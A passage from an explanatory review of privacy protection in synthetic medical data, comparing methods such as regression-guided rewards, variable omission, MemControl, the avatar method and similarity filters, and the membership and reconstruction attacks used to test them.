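Before training the generator, the team fitted an ordinary regression to the real data, for example to predict death in intensive care from age, oxygen saturation and other measurements. The new reward penalises the generator when its probability of death for a synthetic patient differs from the regression's. If the generator gives a patient a 40% chance of dying and the regression gives 70%, the penalty is 0.09 (0.3 squared) multiplied by a weight the team chooses.

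They tested this on 27,594 intensive-care admissions and on 54,452 people in a US survey, where the regression predicted income assistance.

| | RLSyn | With the new reward | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: correlation with real coefficients | 0.054 | 0.600 | – |
| Intensive care: AUC for predicting death | 0.765 | 0.835 | 0.851 |
| Intensive care: attack AUC | 0.504 | 0.504 | 1.000 |
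| Survey: correlation with real coefficients | 0.160 | 0.376 | – |
| Survey: attack AUC | 0.501 | 0.496 | 1.000 |

Utility improved greatly, but the distributions of single variables and the correlations between them became slightly less accurate. Since only the reward changed, this is better evidence of the reward's effect than a comparison between unrelated generators.

The attack only measured each person's distance to the nearest synthetic record, so it could easily have missed a small increase in leakage. A better reason to think that leakage hardly rose is that the reward depends on the real patients only through about 13 regression coefficients. By the earlier formula for traces in averages, 13 numbers calculated from more than 20,000 admissions would give an attack AUC below 0.51, even if an adversary could read them exactly. With 500 patients, the AUC would be about 0.55. Jackson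 and colleagues found that the reward also improved predictions when they trained on less data, but they report attacks only for the full datasets.

They suggest that other researchers could use such data to verify a published finding without seeing the patients' records. This would be a poor check, because the generator was trained to reproduce that finding. Suppose the risk of death rises at both very low and very high blood pressure, but the published regression assumes a straight line. The reward would make the synthetic data follow the straight line more closely, so anyone who repeated the analysis would get the same wrong result. The data would be more useful for teaching or testing software. A hospital that only wants to share the regression can publish the coefficients.

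### Leaving out variables

A hospital may hold 100 variables per patient when researchers need only 20. Leaving out the other 80 could reduce leakage to an adversary who knows all 100, and the earlier formula for traces in averages shows by how much.

| Patients in training set | Attack AUC with 20 variables | Attack AUC with 140 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

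*Should we synthesize more than we need* tested the effect of synthesizing extra variables, using 12 medical datasets, mostly hospital discharges and health surveys. For each dataset, the researchers chose between 6 and 20 core variables for a prediction task, then added as many as 120 others. They made 6,354 versions and trained seven kinds of generator on 10,000 records from each.

Leakage did not rise significantly with the number of variables for any generator. The highest relative F1 score was 0.04, well below the 0.2 that some researchers treat as acceptable. Utility for the core task hardly changed either. The largest loss was for the normalizing flow generator, where 120 extra variables would lower the AUC of predictions by about 0.05.

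Theory also predicts almost no effect with 10,000 patients, so the result is weak evidence about a clinic with 200. The main attack also used only facts that an adversary might know, so an extra laboratory result would not help it. The researchers repeated the attack with all the variables and again found no significant trend. But the highest leakage score came from the Bayesian network, the only generator whose statistical results became more reliable with extra variables. It had that score on a Canadian health survey with more than 78 extra variables, and the researchers suggest that it may have been overfitting.

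Leaving variables out makes much more sense for gene-expression data. With 1,000 patients, cutting 978 independent genes to 100 would lower the AUC in the formula from 0.76 to 0.59. If the researchers need only those 100 genes, this reduces leakage without making the data less useful to them.

A hospital that expects many requests also has to decide whether to remove the variables before training or after generation. If it trains a new generator on the same patients for each request, an adversary can combine the synthetic files. It can instead generate one large synthetic file and give each team only the columns it needs. All the teams together can then learn no more than they could from the large file.

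### Adjusting a small part of an image model

Developers often build a medical image generator by training a model of ordinary pictures further on scans. This usually adjusts all the model's parameters, which gives it ample capacity to store particular scans. *MemControl* (Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) instead freezes most of the parameters. The few left to train can't store many images, but they may be enough to adapt a pretrained model to produce chest X-rays.

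Choosing which parts to adjust is difficult. MemControl searches for a good combination by turning adjustment on or off for each of 13 or 16 blocks of the network. For each combination it tries, it trains the model on a small set of X-rays that includes 100 images repeated 50 times each to force memorisation, then measures image quality and memorisation. It picks the combination on the Pareto front with the lowest average of the two scores and retrains that version on about 110,000 X-rays.

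| Parameters adjusted | FID | Training images extracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 323.78 | 0 |
| All | 35.79 | 356 |
| Attention layers | 40.28 | 358 |
| A small set chosen by DiffFit | 15.19 | 69 |
| A small set chosen by SV-DIFF | 12.77 | 63 |
| MemControl's selection | 11.93 | 28 |

MemControl adjusted only 0.019% of the parameters and did much better than full training on both measures. But full training was a weak baseline, like generator E in the earlier example. Two existing methods, DiffFit and SV-DIFF, had already achieved most of the improvement. MemControl had less than half as many extracted images as SV-DIFF, with nearly the same FID. Freezing parameters doesn't always help, since adjusting only the attention layers left as many extracted images as full training.

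The extraction test generates many images from each prompt and looks for groups that are nearly identical. It can count images that aren't copies learned during fine-tuning. When Dutt and colleagues applied it to photographs of everyday objects, it counted 105 extracted images from a model that hadn't been fine-tuned on those photographs and 108 from MemControl. Either the original model had already seen the photographs or the test counted similar images as copies. The test can also miss patients who affect the output without being copied, and it included no comparison with patients outside the training set.

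The 2025 results on network size from Bonnaire's and Dar's teams, described earlier, broadly support the idea behind MemControl, but neither team tested MemControl itself. A fair test would compare it with training the full network but stopping early, which may give similar protection without a search.

### Choosing one dataset out of a thousand

A hospital can produce many synthetic datasets and publish the best one instead of improving the generator. *Privacy-by-Design Approach to Generate Two Virtual Clinical Trials for Multiple Sclerosis* describes this for two drug trials, CLARITY and ADVANCE. The researchers used the avatar method, which creates one synthetic patient for each real one by blending the records of that patient's nearest neighbours. Some of the researchers work at Octopize, which sells the software.

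The study tested 216 combinations of settings for each trial, running each combination five times with different random numbers to produce 1,080 datasets per trial. Blending fewer neighbours improved fidelity but reduced privacy. Giving some variables more weight and recording others more coarsely could improve the balance between the two.

Most of the datasets reproduced the main result of their trial, but very few reproduced the secondary results as well. Only four of the 1,080 datasets for CLARITY matched all the published results on how well the drug worked. None of the datasets for ADVANCE did at first, but 14 did once the researchers ignored a dosing schedule that never reached the market. The researchers chose one dataset for each trial and published its placebo group.

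The chosen files do reproduce those results, even if partly by luck, but for questions that weren't part of the selection they are no more reliable than other output from the same settings. The choice also depends on the real data, so it can reveal a little about the patients, but picking one file out of 1,080 conveys at most about 10 bits of information.

Chance matters more when the choice depends on an estimated privacy score. Suppose 100 settings all have a true attack AUC of 0.60, and chance typically moves each measurement by about 0.02. The lowest measured AUC will be around 0.55, and the hospital may believe it has found a safer setting. On the graph, this setting would lie to the left of the others and seem to be on the front. The hospital can avoid this mistake by using one group of outsiders to choose a setting, then generating new data with that setting and repeating the attack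 with a different group.

The trial researchers measured privacy mainly by the hidden rate, the share of real patients whose closest avatar is not their own. The chosen datasets had hidden rates of 85.0% and 93.2%. Octopize recommends more than 90%, but the researchers accepted anything above 80%.

A high hidden rate is weak evidence of privacy at any cut-off. A patient's avatar is a blend of the neighbours' records, and the patient's record goes into the neighbours' avatars. The avatar closest to a patient's record may therefore belong to someone else because it contains that patient's data.

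*Neighborhood Watch* attacked the avatar method on other datasets and found serious leakage despite high hidden rates. In data from 2,139 people with HIV, the hidden rate was 87%. The attackers ran the method 200 times to learn what kind of avatar each person tends to produce, then inferred the most likely person behind each published one. They were right for 29% of avatars, compared with 4% when they picked the closest person. This attack requires the whole real dataset, so it is a stress test that a typical adversary could not run. A membership attack that didn't need to know who was in the training set found about five to seven times as many members as guessing would, while wrongly flagging 10% of outsiders.

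The ADVANCE dataset has a further weakness, because its avatars blend only two neighbours. Each avatar therefore lies on a straight line between two real patients in the compressed version of the data where the blending happens. If two avatars come from the same pair of patients, the line through them also passes through both patients. Where two such lines cross, there is probably a real patient who belongs to both pairs. *Neighborhood Watch* used this to reconstruct a significant part of a breast-tumour dataset. The study did not attack the published trial data, so it is uncertain how exposed those patients are.

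In the same experiments, a related method called Simulant improved the trade-off between usefulness and privacy on the HIV data. It takes each feature, or group of correlated features, from a randomly chosen neighbour and adds noise. With ten neighbours, classifiers trained on its output were 84.8% accurate, compared with 79.4% for avatars. The membership attack identified about 20% of Simulant's training patients at the same false positive rate, compared with roughly half or more for avatars. Simulant did much worse than avatars on California house prices, so its advantage depends on the data.

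### Deleting records that are too close

Before releasing synthetic data, some companies delete every record that is identical or very similar to a training record. This similarity filter prevents the most obvious failure, in which a user finds a real patient's record in the file.

The filter also deletes many harmless records. Pilgram and colleagues point out that a copied record may match 250 people in the population and so identify none of them. Like other distance measures, the filter misses traces in averages and single revealing values.

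More seriously, the deletions leave holes, which can expose patients just as missing exact matches can. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, show this with a two-variable dataset. After filtering, the plot of synthetic records has an empty circle around each training record.

Suppose an unfiltered file would contain, on average, 0.5 synthetic records within the filter's distance of a typical person. After filtering, no training patient has a synthetic record within that distance, but about 61% of outsiders have none either, by chance, so the absence is weak evidence of membership. If the hospital publishes ten times as many records, the average rises to five, and fewer than 1% of outsiders have no synthetic record that close. The adversary can then identify every training patient of this kind with very few false positives. A test that treats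 only closeness as a sign of membership would miss this completely, because the training patients are now unusually far from the synthetic data.

Publishing the similarity scores increases leakage, because it allows the reconstruction attack mentioned earlier. If adding one record to a file changes the share of exact matches, that record was in the training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro reconstructed 78% to 100% of the most unusual training records by repeating such checks and altering records that nearly matched. They tested five generators on five datasets, none of which contained patient records.

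Differential privacy did not stop the attack because the scores were computed directly from the real data without added noise. A filter has the same flaw, since it uses the real records again after private training. A hospital that publishes a single file without scores avoids the reconstruction attack, but the file still has the holes left by the filter.

Another approach is to train the generator to avoid producing records close to real ones, so that there are fewer to delete afterwards. AdsGAN, one of the generators Achterberg and colleagues tested, does this with an extra penalty. On the census data, 31% of real records were closer to a synthetic record than to another real one, compared with 34% for CTGAN. The membership attack had an AUC of 0.505 against both generators, so any privacy benefit was too small for the attack to detect.

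Like the holdout tests described earlier, the filter is more useful as a warning that the generator may be copying than as a way to remove copies. Deleting the copies leaves a generator that will make more of them. Retraining it with more patients or for less time deals with the cause.
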